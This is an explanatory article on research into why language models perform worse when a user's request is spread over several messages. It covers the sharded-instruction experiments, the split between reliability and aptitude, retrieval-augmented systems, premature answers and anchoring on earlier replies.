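# How language models lose track of what a user wants when a request is spread over several messages

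## How a user's goal is built up over a conversation

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of text. People often spread one task over several messages, making the request first, adding a missing detail later, and then correcting something. Experiments since 2025 have shown that models that solve a task from one complete message often fail at the same task when it arrives in pieces, or when the user changes or refuses something along the way.

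To succeed in such a conversation, a model has to work out what the user currently wants done, rather than what someone has only mentioned. This is called goal attribution. People do it for each other all the time, usually without noticing, but it is harder than it looks for a model, partly because of the form in which the model receives the conversation.

### What the model receives

A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the assistant, and a multi-turn conversation has several of each. When the user sends a message, the application normally passes the model the whole transcript so far, often with an opening instruction from the developer on top. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, write this input as a sequence. With u for the user's messages and a for the assistant's replies, the input before the third reply is

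H₃ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

The transcript also includes the model's own earlier replies, a₁ and a₂. No separate record of the goal carries over between turns unless the developer adds one, so the model has to infer the goal from the transcript again for every reply.

When a user changes the date of a booking during a conversation, the old date stays in the transcript, whereas a form on a booking website would overwrite it. Only the user's later words show that the old date no longer counts. The assistant's guesses also stay in the transcript.

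Researchers usually describe a goal as a task plus its details. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) represents the user's goal at each turn as a function (the task, such as finding a restaurant) and a set of arguments (the details, such as the city and the cuisine). It separately lists the arguments the user has revealed so far. A request is underspecified when it leaves out details needed to carry it out correctly.

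A request can also leave the task itself unclear. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a way to produce such requests. The method replaces the verbs in a complete request with vague ones, so that "summarize" becomes "work on" and "translate" becomes "process", but keeps every parameter and constraint. Most of the evidence, however, concerns requests that state the task but leave out details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and gave them one at a time. They put the overall aim in the first message of every conversation, as did Chen and colleagues.

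### Why people leave things out

Laziness may partly explain why users underspecify their requests. Laban and Hayashi link such requests to the "principle of least effort", an old idea in the study of language that people put no more work into an utterance than they must. But the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) point out in *Grounding in Communication* that this principle alone predicts the wrong behaviour, because it assumes that speakers produce flawless utterances which listeners understand at once. Real speakers run out of time, make mistakes, and often know too little about the listener to judge which details are needed.

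Clark and Brennan therefore prefer a principle of least *collaborative* effort, under which people try to minimise the total work both sides do, from the first attempt at saying something until both accept that it has been understood. Saying something incomplete and letting the other person help can take less effort overall than composing the perfect sentence alone. People also deliberately give long information in instalments. In one telephone call they quote, a caller gives his address in chunks and waits for the listener to repeat each one. On this view, a short opening message is reasonable from someone who expects the partner to help.

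Sometimes, though, the missing detail does not exist yet. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) argued that people who use document search systems have noticed a gap in what they know, and that it is unrealistic to ask them to specify what would fill it, since that is the knowledge they lack. They also expected the user's view of the problem to shift with each exchange. In their design study, only two of thirty-five subjects had a need that looked suitable for ordinary matching of a query against documents, though this figure is rough because it rests on the researchers' own intuitive judgement.

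*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to chat assistants. In its example, a user wants a personal essay about a hard lesson and finds the first draft wrong, but can't say why. She suggests "Maybe a unique tone?" but has no answer when the assistant asks what kind. An overly emotional draft helps her more than the question did, because she can react to it. After several more turns, she realises that she wants something emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

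If the user knows a detail of her goal but has not mentioned it, the model can find it out by asking. But even a careful reading of the transcript cannot reveal a preference she has not yet formed.

### How people reach a shared understanding

Clark and Brennan use the term grounding for the way people add to their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. His question becomes part of their common ground only when her answer shows that she has understood it. People stop checking once both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", a standard that is stricter for a telephone number than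 for gossip.

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes an earlier experiment that shows the procedure at work. In each of eight pairs, two students sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen with identical sets of twelve cards showing abstract figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to reproduce it through talk alone. Each pair did this six times.

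One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the sixth round he called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. Only 2% of placements were wrong. The short label worked because the pair had agreed on it earlier, and a newcomer who heard only round six might well not have known which figure he meant. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work which found that speakers shorten their descriptions in this way only if the listener can reply.

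The account rests on sixteen students describing shapes, and identifying a shape is simpler than delegating a task. Still, it explains why users may not correct a chat assistant's guesses. People usually take a fitting reply as evidence that they were understood. If I ask a question and you answer it, I assume you understood it. A user who asks for a booking email and gets a finished one will naturally assume the assistant had the information it needed. If the model filled the gaps with guesses, that assumption is wrong, but the user has no particular reason to clarify the request.

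The medium adds to this. Clark and Brennan noted in 1991 that text in typed conferencing stays on the screen for review, which helps, but that typing takes more effort than speaking and even an "okay" is harder to time. This makes small checks of understanding harder, so people will probably make fewer of them.

### A work dinner, message by message

Suppose Maya, who runs an office, wants an assistant to choose a restaurant for a work dinner and write the booking request, and sends it six messages. A requirement is active if it applies at the current point in the conversation. Inactive content is anything said earlier that does not apply now, because the user rejected it, replaced it or never adopted it.

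| Maya's message | Active requirements | Inactive content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for a restaurant and a booking request for a work dinner on Thursday, eight people | Choose restaurant and write request; dinner; Thursday; eight people | None |
| 2. Turns down the assistant's suggestion to make it a lunch, which would be cheaper | Choose restaurant and write request; dinner; Thursday; eight people | Lunch |
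| 3. Wants somewhere relaxed, "like Rossi's, where we went in spring" | Choose restaurant and write request; dinner; Thursday; eight people; relaxed | Lunch; Rossi's as the venue |
| 4. Moves the dinner to Wednesday, without comment on Marlow's, a grill that the assistant has just proposed | Choose restaurant and write request; dinner; Wednesday; eight people; relaxed | Lunch; Rossi's as the venue; Thursday; Marlow's (proposed, not adopted) |
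| 5. Asks what the bill would be if the Leeds office came too and they were twelve | Choose restaurant and write request; dinner; Wednesday; eight people; relaxed. For this reply only: estimate the cost for twelve | Lunch; Rossi's as the venue; Thursday; Marlow's; twelve as the size of the booking |
| 6. Mentions that two of the guests are vegan and asks for the final booking request | Choose restaurant and write request; dinner; Wednesday; eight people; relaxed; vegan food for two | Lunch; Rossi's as the venue; Thursday; Marlow's; twelve people |

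A request for a table for twelve at Rossi's on Thursday would use only details from the transcript, but the party size, restaurant and day would all be wrong.

Some of these rows are harder than others. The refusal in message 2 should leave the list unchanged. Rossi's in message 3 is an example rather than a requirement, so the model has to guess which features of the place Maya has in mind. The model should answer the question about twelve people properly, but it shouldn't keep the number as a requirement afterwards. Marlow's is still undecided. Maya moved on, which shows that she understood the proposal but not that she agreed to it, so a human assistant would probably check with her.

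Messages 4 and 6 both add a new fact, but only one changes the goal. Tack and colleagues distinguish a reveal, where the assistant learns more about an unchanged goal, from a revision, where the goal itself changes. The vegan guests are a reveal, because they were coming all along, and Wednesday is a revision. Not every formal model allows for both. Kim and colleagues assume that a user's requirements only become more numerous or more specific, and they acknowledge that this ignores users who backtrack.

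Chen and colleagues call the requirements still in effect the "active intent" and show that a single later message can change the correct answer. In their example, a user is working out the price of four bags and then suggests buying two. The correct answer is $300 if the user drops the suggestion and $150 if the user adopts it. The suggestion is the same in both versions, so a model cannot tell from that sentence alone how many bags the user wants.

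### Which tests measure this ability

Tests with several turns existed well before 2025; MT-bench was an early and popular one. Laban and Hayashi reviewed this work and found that most of it treats conversation as *episodic*, meaning that each turn sets a subtask that relates to earlier turns but that a grader can score by itself. For example, a test might have the model summarise a report and then translate the summary into French. The second request depends on the first, but it arrives complete, and nothing in it changes what the summary should have been. Maya's conversation, by contrast, leads to a single result, and learning about the two vegans may rule out a restaurant that was fine until then.

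A small control experiment by Laban and Hayashi supports the distinction. They had two models translate ten-sentence German documents into English, either all at once or two sentences per turn. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 all at once and 42.1 in pieces, while GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. So spreading a task over several turns does not by itself make models perform worse, at least when they can finish each piece as it arrives. Laban and Hayashi caution that BLEU is poor at detecting errors that only show across a whole document.

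From this they hypothesize that a task will cause trouble when the model must produce something new and not just pick out an answer, the instruction contains several separate specifications, and each new piece can change the entire solution.

Older tests also generally used different tasks for long conversations than for single messages, so a low score could be due to either the conversation or a harder task. The newer experiments give the same model the same task in both forms, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the conversation lowers performance.

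Percentage points and relative drops can give very different impressions of that difference. Laban and Hayashi report average scores of about 90% for complete single messages and 65% for piecemeal conversations. That is a fall of 25 percentage points (90 minus 65) and a relative drop of 28% (25 divided by 90). On a web research task in the study by Tack and colleagues, the model DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 36% to 15%. That is a smaller fall in points (21) but a larger relative drop (58%), because the model started from a lower score. Laban and Hayashi's headline figure of 39% differs from the 28% calculated from their average scores because it is a mean of relative drops calculated separately for each model and task.

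## The 2025 experiment that split complete instructions into pieces

Several later studies build on an experiment that Laban and Hayashi ran with Yingbo Zhou and Jennifer Neville. They first published it in May 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 later named the paper one of its Outstanding Papers. The researchers took complete instructions whose answers a grader could already score, cut each instruction into pieces called shards, and had a simulated user give the model at most one shard per turn. Together the shards make up the original instruction, so the correct answer stays the same. The researchers call the drop in performance from the complete instruction to the sharded one "lost in conversation".

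### One problem in two forms

Laban and Hayashi give an example from GSM8K, a collection of elementary maths word problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. Since 8 melt each hour, his pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in 5 hours.

In the sharded version, the user gives the same facts over five messages.

| Message | What the user reveals | Answer the facts support so far |
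|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to know when Jay will be ready | None |
| 2 | Jay is getting ready to fight his sister with snowballs | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 an hour | None |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

After the fourth message, three hours looks correct, because 60 ÷ 20 = 3 and the user has given no sign that anything is missing. The fifth message makes that answer wrong, so to get the problem right, the model has to either wait for that message before answering or drop its first answer and work the problem out again.

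### How the researchers made the shards

The first shard gives the overall aim. Each later shard adds one fact or requirement and has to make sense by itself, so that the user can give these later shards in any order. Together, the shards must include everything the task requires, and their wording should stay close to the original instruction.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the split instructions. It marked the separate pieces of information in each original instruction, and the researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three pieces. GPT-4o then rewrote each remaining piece as something a person might type in a chat.

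The researchers then tested whether splitting an instruction had lost information. A model attempted the original instruction ten times, the shards joined into one message ten times, and the joined shards in shuffled order ten times. An instruction stayed in the experiment only if both joined versions scored at least 80% of the original's average. Finally, two of the researchers read every instruction that had passed and edited or rejected those whose shards seemed unnatural. The manual work took about three hours per 100 instructions.

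### The simulated user and the scoring

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, played the user. It had all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it chose the shard that fitted best and reworded it lightly. For example, if the assistant asked how many snowballs Jay needs, the user could reply with the target of 60. The assistant received only the background the task required, such as the layout of a database. It got no warning that the request was incomplete, because Laban and Hayashi wanted to see what models do by default.

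GPT-4o-mini also sorted the assistant's replies into seven types: an answer attempt, a single clarifying question, a list of questions, a general discussion, a set of alternative answers, a refusal, or an empty reply. When a reply contained an answer attempt, GPT-4o-mini extracted the answer, and a grader for that task scored it. The setup was simpler for two of the six tasks, captions and summaries, where the model had to attempt an answer at every turn and no language model played the user.

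These automated steps can make mistakes, so the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand. (The paper gives the sample size as 200 in its text and 100 in a caption.) The simulated user revealed exactly one shard in 96% of its messages, the sorting was right for 95% of replies, and 98% of the conversations were valid overall. Errors this rare cannot explain a drop of tens of points, but the check doesn't show whether real users behave like the simulated one.

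On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, a conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer. A model therefore gets up to five tries at the sharded snowball problem and only one at the complete version, and a lucky early guess counts as a success. This favours the sharded conversations. But the conversation also ends with the reply to the last shard, which puts them at a disadvantage because a model that uses that reply to check something with the user never gets to answer.

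### Three ways of giving the same information

Laban and Hayashi compare three conditions. FULL gives the model the original instruction in one message. SHARDED spreads the shards over several turns. CONCAT joins the shards into one message as a bulleted list and asks the model to take every point into account. (Two further conditions, RECAP and SNOWBALL, repeat earlier messages as a possible remedy.)

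CONCAT uses the same reworded text as SHARDED but gives it to the model all at once, as in FULL. If the rewording had lost information or made the instructions confusing, models would do badly in CONCAT too.

The researchers prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks, around 600 in all. They tested 15 models from eight developers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition. The experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

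The scores below are averages of the results that Laban and Hayashi give for each of the 15 models. The average for summaries covers 13 models, because the documents were too long for the other two.

| Task | What the model has to write | Source of the instructions | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Relative drop, FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% |
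| Database | A database query | Spider | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% |
| Actions | Commands to other software, such as a music player | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% |
| Maths | The answer to a word problem | GSM8K | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% |
| Captions | A sentence describing a table | ToTTo | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summaries | A summary of about twenty documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% |

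In CONCAT, models kept 95.1% of their FULL score on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Even on the database task, where the rewording lowered scores by about 7 points, spreading the shards over several turns lowered them by another 45. The rewording hurt small models more. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept between 86% and 92% of their FULL scores.

Only instructions that passed the 80% test entered the experiment. That test removed the cases where rewording did the most damage, which partly guaranteed a good CONCAT score. The control does show that rewording didn't cause the losses on these instructions, but it can't show that rewording is harmless in general. A later experiment with search engines found that rewording often does harm.

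### Three figures for the same loss

Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on every task, except that Cohere's Command A scored 27.7 on captions in FULL and 27.9 in SHARDED. Laban and Hayashi say there were no exceptions, despite this tiny one in their results. The average relative drop was 39%.

People also quote drops of 25 points and 35% from the same paper. The 39% figure is the average relative drop across all models and tasks. GPT-4o, for example, kept 69% of its FULL score on code, 45% on databases, 68% on actions, 72% on maths, 49% on captions and 44% on summaries. That averages 58%, a loss of 42%. Across all 15 models, the average score kept was 61%, a loss of 39%.

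The 25-point fall comes from the averages of 90% and 65% in the paper's introduction, which are hard to match to the detailed results. Averaged over all models and tasks, the paper's scores fall 27 points, from 66.5 to 39.6. So the size of the fall is about right, but a starting score of 90% is typical of good models on the right-or-wrong tasks and much too high for captions and summaries.

The 35% is out of date. Laban and Hayashi gave it in the caption to the first figure of their May 2025 preprint, but gave 39% in the abstract. The conference version has 39% in both places.

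Strong and weak models lost similar shares of their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average in FULL, lost 35.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest, lost 37.5%. Losses ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to just under 50% for OLMo 2 13B.

On individual tasks, though, models with similar scores in FULL could have very different scores in sharded conversations. On actions, Command A and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored above 95 in FULL, but in sharded conversations Command A scored 72 and Claude scored 33.

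### Lower ability or less consistency

A model can give different replies to the same message on different runs. A lower average could therefore mean that the model can no longer solve some tasks, or that it still can but manages it less often. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi use three measures. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of the same instruction, each between 0 and 100, then

P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

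A = the 90th percentile of the scores

U = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

P is the mean score. A, the aptitude, is roughly what the model scores in its best runs. U, the unreliability, is the gap between the scores of its good runs and its bad ones. The researchers calculate each measure for each instruction separately, with N = 10, and then average over instructions.

The paper gives an example with ten instructions, each run ten times. When each instruction arrives in one complete message, a model solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth. When the instructions are split across several messages, its mean score falls from 90 to 60, which could happen in two different ways.

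| Condition | Runs the model gets right | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | All runs of nine instructions | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| SHARDED, first possibility | All runs of six instructions | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| SHARDED, second possibility | Six or seven runs out of ten on each of nine instructions | 60 | 90 | 90 |

In the first possibility, the model can no longer solve three of the nine instructions. In the second, it can still solve all nine, but a user can't rely on it to solve any of them.

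Splitting the instructions across messages hurt the models' reliability much more than their aptitude. Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, a relative drop of 15% (given as 16% in the paper's text), while unreliability rose from about 24 points to 50, an increase of 112%. With complete messages, stronger models were also more consistent. GPT-4.1's unreliability was 14 points, compared with 49 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the instructions were split, the figures were 47 and 56, so GPT-4.1 lost most of its advantage in consistency.

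The two measures are harder to separate than this suggests on right-or-wrong tasks, where every run scores either 0 or 100. With ten runs, the 90th percentile is 100 if at least two runs succeed, and the 10th percentile is 0 if at least two fail. An instruction that the model solves eight times out of ten therefore gets the same aptitude and unreliability (100 and 100) as one it solves only twice.

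If spreading a request over several messages simply made it harder, so that the chance of success fell from nearly 100% to about 50%, the formulas would give a huge rise in unreliability and no loss of aptitude. The finding therefore shows that models can usually still solve the task on some runs, but it doesn't show that randomness causes the failures.

### Fewer pieces, lower temperature and longer reasoning

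Few people split a request into pieces as small as these, so Laban and Hayashi tested whether the size of the pieces matters. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each, made coarser versions with as few as two shards, and ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Much of the decline in performance appeared with only two messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one complete message to 49 with two. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45, and its aptitude fell from 90 to 68.

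Laban and Hayashi conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference and that only giving everything at once improves reliability. This seems a bit strong for GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept rising, to 65 points with four shards and 71 with eight. They also point out that these instructions are more complex than most in the experiment, which have three to five shards. With simpler requests, going from one message to two might well do less harm.

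But the translation test showed that having several turns isn't enough to cause the loss. The length of the conversation is also an unlikely cause, because the tasks other than the summaries typically fit within 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for these models.

A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. With complete messages, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 49.8 to 51.0.

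Some of the remaining variation came from the simulated user, whose wording also changes from run to run. But the unreliability of the two tested models stayed at about 30 points even when the temperature was set to zero for both the simulated user and the model. Models are not perfectly repeatable even at zero temperature, and Laban and Hayashi think that one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

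Reasoning models did no better. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, lost 36% and 39%. Their replies were a third longer on average than those of the other models. Longer replies tend to contain more assumptions about what the user wants, which may cancel out the benefit of the extra reasoning.

### Newer models

All 15 models date from early 2025 or before. Laban's team has since re-tested the six tasks on newer models, from GPT-5 onward. The loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's early 2026 article *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

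This figure is less well supported than the original 39%. The Decoder's source is a post on X, and the project's own page, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, gives only the 39%. The Decoder's article also says the new figure compares SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. Models score slightly lower in CONCAT than in FULL, so if the baseline did change, part of the improvement comes from the lower baseline.

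*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a separate September 2026 test of five models. Scores fell from FULL to SHARDED by 13.7 points for Luna (a recent OpenAI model), 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek and 22.4 for Qwen. As before, losses were large on databases and actions, and ranking the models by FULL score gave a different order from ranking them by loss.

GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, so its results can be used to compare them. Its loss of about 28 points in the 2025 experiment shows that the two are not on the same scale, so a low figure in the newer test doesn't by itself mean that a model has improved. Within the newer test, however, Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o. Both sources suggest that newer models lose fewer points than older ones, but still lose a substantial number.

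### Assistants that search before they answer

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages in a collection of documents and the model receives them along with the user's message. Splitting up a request could do extra harm in these systems, because it changes what the system searches for as well as what the model reads.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the same three conditions to such systems, using 750 questions that require several linked facts. For example, a user might say that the person who voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire created the thing she is asking about. The system must identify the actor before it can work out what she means. Later clues often refer back to earlier ones, so the simulated user gave them in a fixed order.

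Handa and Azad tested ten models with seven search methods and with no search, across 1.5 million conversations in total. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer, and kept the rule of counting the best attempt in each conversation.

Without search, the average score fell from 23.0 for complete questions to 19.0 in sharded conversations, a relative drop of 17%. With search, scores were higher in both conditions, but sharded conversations still scored 5.1 points (11.7%) lower when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and 7.1 points (16.3%) lower when it searched with only the latest one.

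These losses are much smaller than 39%. Laban and Hayashi expected the worst losses where the model has to write something new, and the answers here are short facts, so the smaller losses roughly fit their hypothesis. This is only weak support, because the models and the scoring also differ.

CONCAT lets Handa and Azad divide the loss into two parts:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

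The first part is the loss from rewording the question, and the second is the loss from spreading it over several turns. The table gives the results in F1 points, where a negative loss means the score rose. It covers four of the search methods, each searching with all the messages so far, and no search.

| Search method | FULL score | Lost to rewording | Lost to spreading over turns | Total loss |
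|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (matches meaning) | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph of linked facts) | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG (an earlier graph method) | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

BM25, which looks for passages containing the same words as the query, did worse only because the question was reworded. It found 45.6% of the relevant passages when given the original question but only 18.6% when given the joined shards. Spreading the shards over several turns improved the results over the joined shards, because the system searched again at every turn and could find passages it had missed.

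HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out the names in the query before it searches. The names are the same in both wordings, so rewording lowered its score only slightly, and most of its loss came from the conversation. Two other methods that extract names or keywords first also lost less than 3 points to rewording.

HippoRAG2 had the highest score on complete questions and also lost the most points when the questions were split across messages. The loss did not always come from worse search results. When it searched with only the latest message, it found 74.8% of the relevant passages at some point in the conversation, compared with 70.7% when it searched with the complete question, but its answers still scored 9.9 points lower.

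Handa and Azad also compared pairs of conversations in which all the relevant passages were found in both the complete and the sharded version. The sharded versions still scored 11.6 points lower. They conclude that models struggle to combine evidence from different turns.

That may be true, but their set-up could also explain part of the loss. In each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and the passages found for that turn. It no longer has the passages from earlier turns, except for any content the assistant repeated in a reply. The model may therefore have failed in some conversations because it no longer had the text, and a developer could fix that by keeping the old passages.

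As in the 2025 experiment, consistency suffered more than performance on the best runs. Aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7, an increase of 47%. Average scores fell much more for some models than for others. Luna had the highest average in both conditions but lost 5.4 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, though its unreliability nearly doubled. It finished level with Llama 3.3 70B, which had scored 5.1 points higher on complete questions.

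## Early answers and reliance on them

Laban and Hayashi trace the losses in their experiment to early guesses. The user's first message leaves something out, and the model fills the gap with an assumption. It then writes a premature answer, a full solution offered before the user has given the details it depends on. The old answer is still in the transcript when the user supplies the missing detail, and the model edits it instead of starting again, so parts of the wrong guess remain. This last step is an example of anchoring, in which a model keeps building on its first interpretation or answer after later messages have contradicted it.

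### A calorie count over six messages

In one of Laban and Hayashi's simulated conversations, the user wants to know the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The assistant is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| What the user says | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1. Asks for the total calorie count | Assumes four kinds of pastry, including a 250-calorie chocolate croissant, and works out a figure for each |
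| 2. Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls | Adds them as a fifth kind, "Type E", and guesses 85 calories each |
| 3. He also baked 300 mini blueberry muffins | Adds them as "Type F" and guesses 120 calories each |
| 4. A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one | Works out mini versions of the pastries it invented |
| 5. A normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories | Calculates 200 × 200 = 40,000 for the rolls |
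| 6. A normal blueberry muffin has 450 calories | Calculates 300 × 150 = 45,000 for the muffins, and stops |

The correct answer is 85,000, the sum of the last two figures. The model had worked out both, but its last reply gave only the 45,000 for the muffins, so the conversation scored zero.

The four pastries the model invented affected its later replies. It spent part of its fourth reply shrinking them and still called the muffins "Type F" at the end. But they didn't directly cause the final mistake. The model's final answer of 45,000 calories includes none of theirs and is wrong because it leaves out the rolls. Laban and Hayashi think the needless complexity made the model forget that the user wanted a total. That is plausible, but a single conversation with one of the weakest models in the experiment can't establish it.

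### Why models answer too soon

Sometimes the user's messages give no sign that anything is missing, as in the snowball problem. In the conversation about pastries, the calorie information was obviously missing, and the model could have asked for it. Instead, it began by listing its assumptions, one of which was that it had this information.

Laban and Hayashi tested whether models fail to ask for clarification because they haven't been told they may. They added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

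A third explanation is training. Developers tune chat models partly on ratings of individual replies, and a complete answer usually looks more helpful than a clarifying question, so models may learn to guess what the user wants instead of asking. Training tasks that always include the full request in the first message could teach the same habit.

The evidence for this is indirect. Herlihy and colleagues (2024), cited by Laban and Hayashi, found that GPT-4 tends to answer directly even when a request is underspecified. In the 2025 experiment, models also usually attempted an answer from the first turn on the database and actions tasks, even though those tasks, unlike captions and summaries, did not require one. These findings show that models answer early, but not why. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model with different rewards, but these studies looked only at finished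 models.

### Patterns in the conversation logs

Laban and Hayashi looked for signs of this mechanism in their logs. They began by grouping conversations by how soon the model first tried to answer. They could do this only for code and maths, because on the other four tasks the model nearly always tried to answer immediately.

| First answer attempt | Mean score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
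| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first fifth, but the rise was not steady for every model. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 66.4 in the fourth fifth to 50.2 in the last, and OLMo 2 13B's fell from 47.3 to 26.4.

These figures show a correlation that could arise even if early answers do no harm. A model that first answers late has more of the facts by then, so its answer should be better. The scoring partly offsets this advantage by giving a model that starts early more attempts.

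Stopping each conversation at the first correct answer could also distort the comparison. If the researchers measured timing against the number of turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth, even if it came in reply to the second of six shards. The earlier groups would then contain only conversations whose first attempt failed.

The second analysis compared answer lengths. On code, databases and summaries, the first answer in a sharded conversation was about as long as the answer to a complete message. Later attempts grew, and the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than those to complete messages. Laban and Hayashi call this answer bloat and see it as a sign that models add to old solutions without removing the assumptions in them. On summaries, models often exceeded a 300-word limit that they mostly kept to when the whole request came in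 one message.

Harder problems take more attempts and may need longer solutions, which could explain some of the growth. But correct programs also averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 with complete instructions, and correct database queries averaged 129 characters, compared with 113. The problems that models still solve in sharded conversations are probably the easier ones, so their solutions should be shorter. The extra length is therefore fairly good evidence of leftover material, although a longer program isn't necessarily a worse one.

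In the summary task, the user supplied two documents per turn and the model had to cite its sources, so the researchers could also see which turns it was using. In summaries written at turn eight, 20% of citations went to documents from turn eight and only 8% each to those from turns two and three. Documents from turn one got 13%, close to the roughly 12% an even spread would give. The documents were assigned to turns at random, so their content can't explain the pattern. Laban and Hayashi describe it as neglect of the middle turns, though the main effect is a preference for the newest documents. Anchoring on an old summary would, if anything, favour older documents, so this looks like a separate weakness.

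Finally, they compared long and short replies. For each model and instruction, they sorted the ten sharded conversations by average reply length and split them into five groups of two.

| Task | Score with the shortest replies | Score with the longest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 42.5 |
| Database | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Maths | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Captions | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 10.3 |
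| Actions | 41.5 | 50.8 |

Longer replies went with lower scores on every task except actions. This comparison is better than the one on timing because every group has the same instructions, so harder problems can't explain the difference. It still doesn't show whether long replies cause the lower scores. They may contain more assumptions that mislead the model later, or a model that is already confused may write more.

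### Removing the model's earlier replies

To find out whether old replies cause the failures, researchers can keep the user's messages and change only the assistant's. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) writes the claim as an inequality. If U is everything the user has said so far and A is the model's earlier replies, then on average

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

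In words, the model is less likely to be right when it can see its own earlier replies.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on the 103 sharded maths problems from the 2025 experiment. They replaced each earlier reply with a placeholder to show that the assistant had responded, and accuracy partly recovered. Some of the failures this corrected had started with a detail the model invented early on. In another, the model carried faulty reasoning from turn to turn until it declared the problem impossible.

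*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reports a larger test that covered all six tasks and five models. The researchers took 2,973 finished sharded conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7.

The five models had lost an average of 18.6 points between the complete and the sharded versions, so the 2.7 points gained by removing their old replies made up only about a seventh of the loss. By this measure, reliance on earlier answers can't account for most of it. But the method may underestimate the effect, because the user's messages were responses to the replies that the researchers removed. If the user had answered "yes" to a question, the model now saw the "yes" without the question.

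The average also combines large changes in both directions. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, removing the replies turned 303 of the original 595 failures into successes, and 195 of the original 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose 22.3 points on actions and fell 13.3 on code. Four of the models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points.

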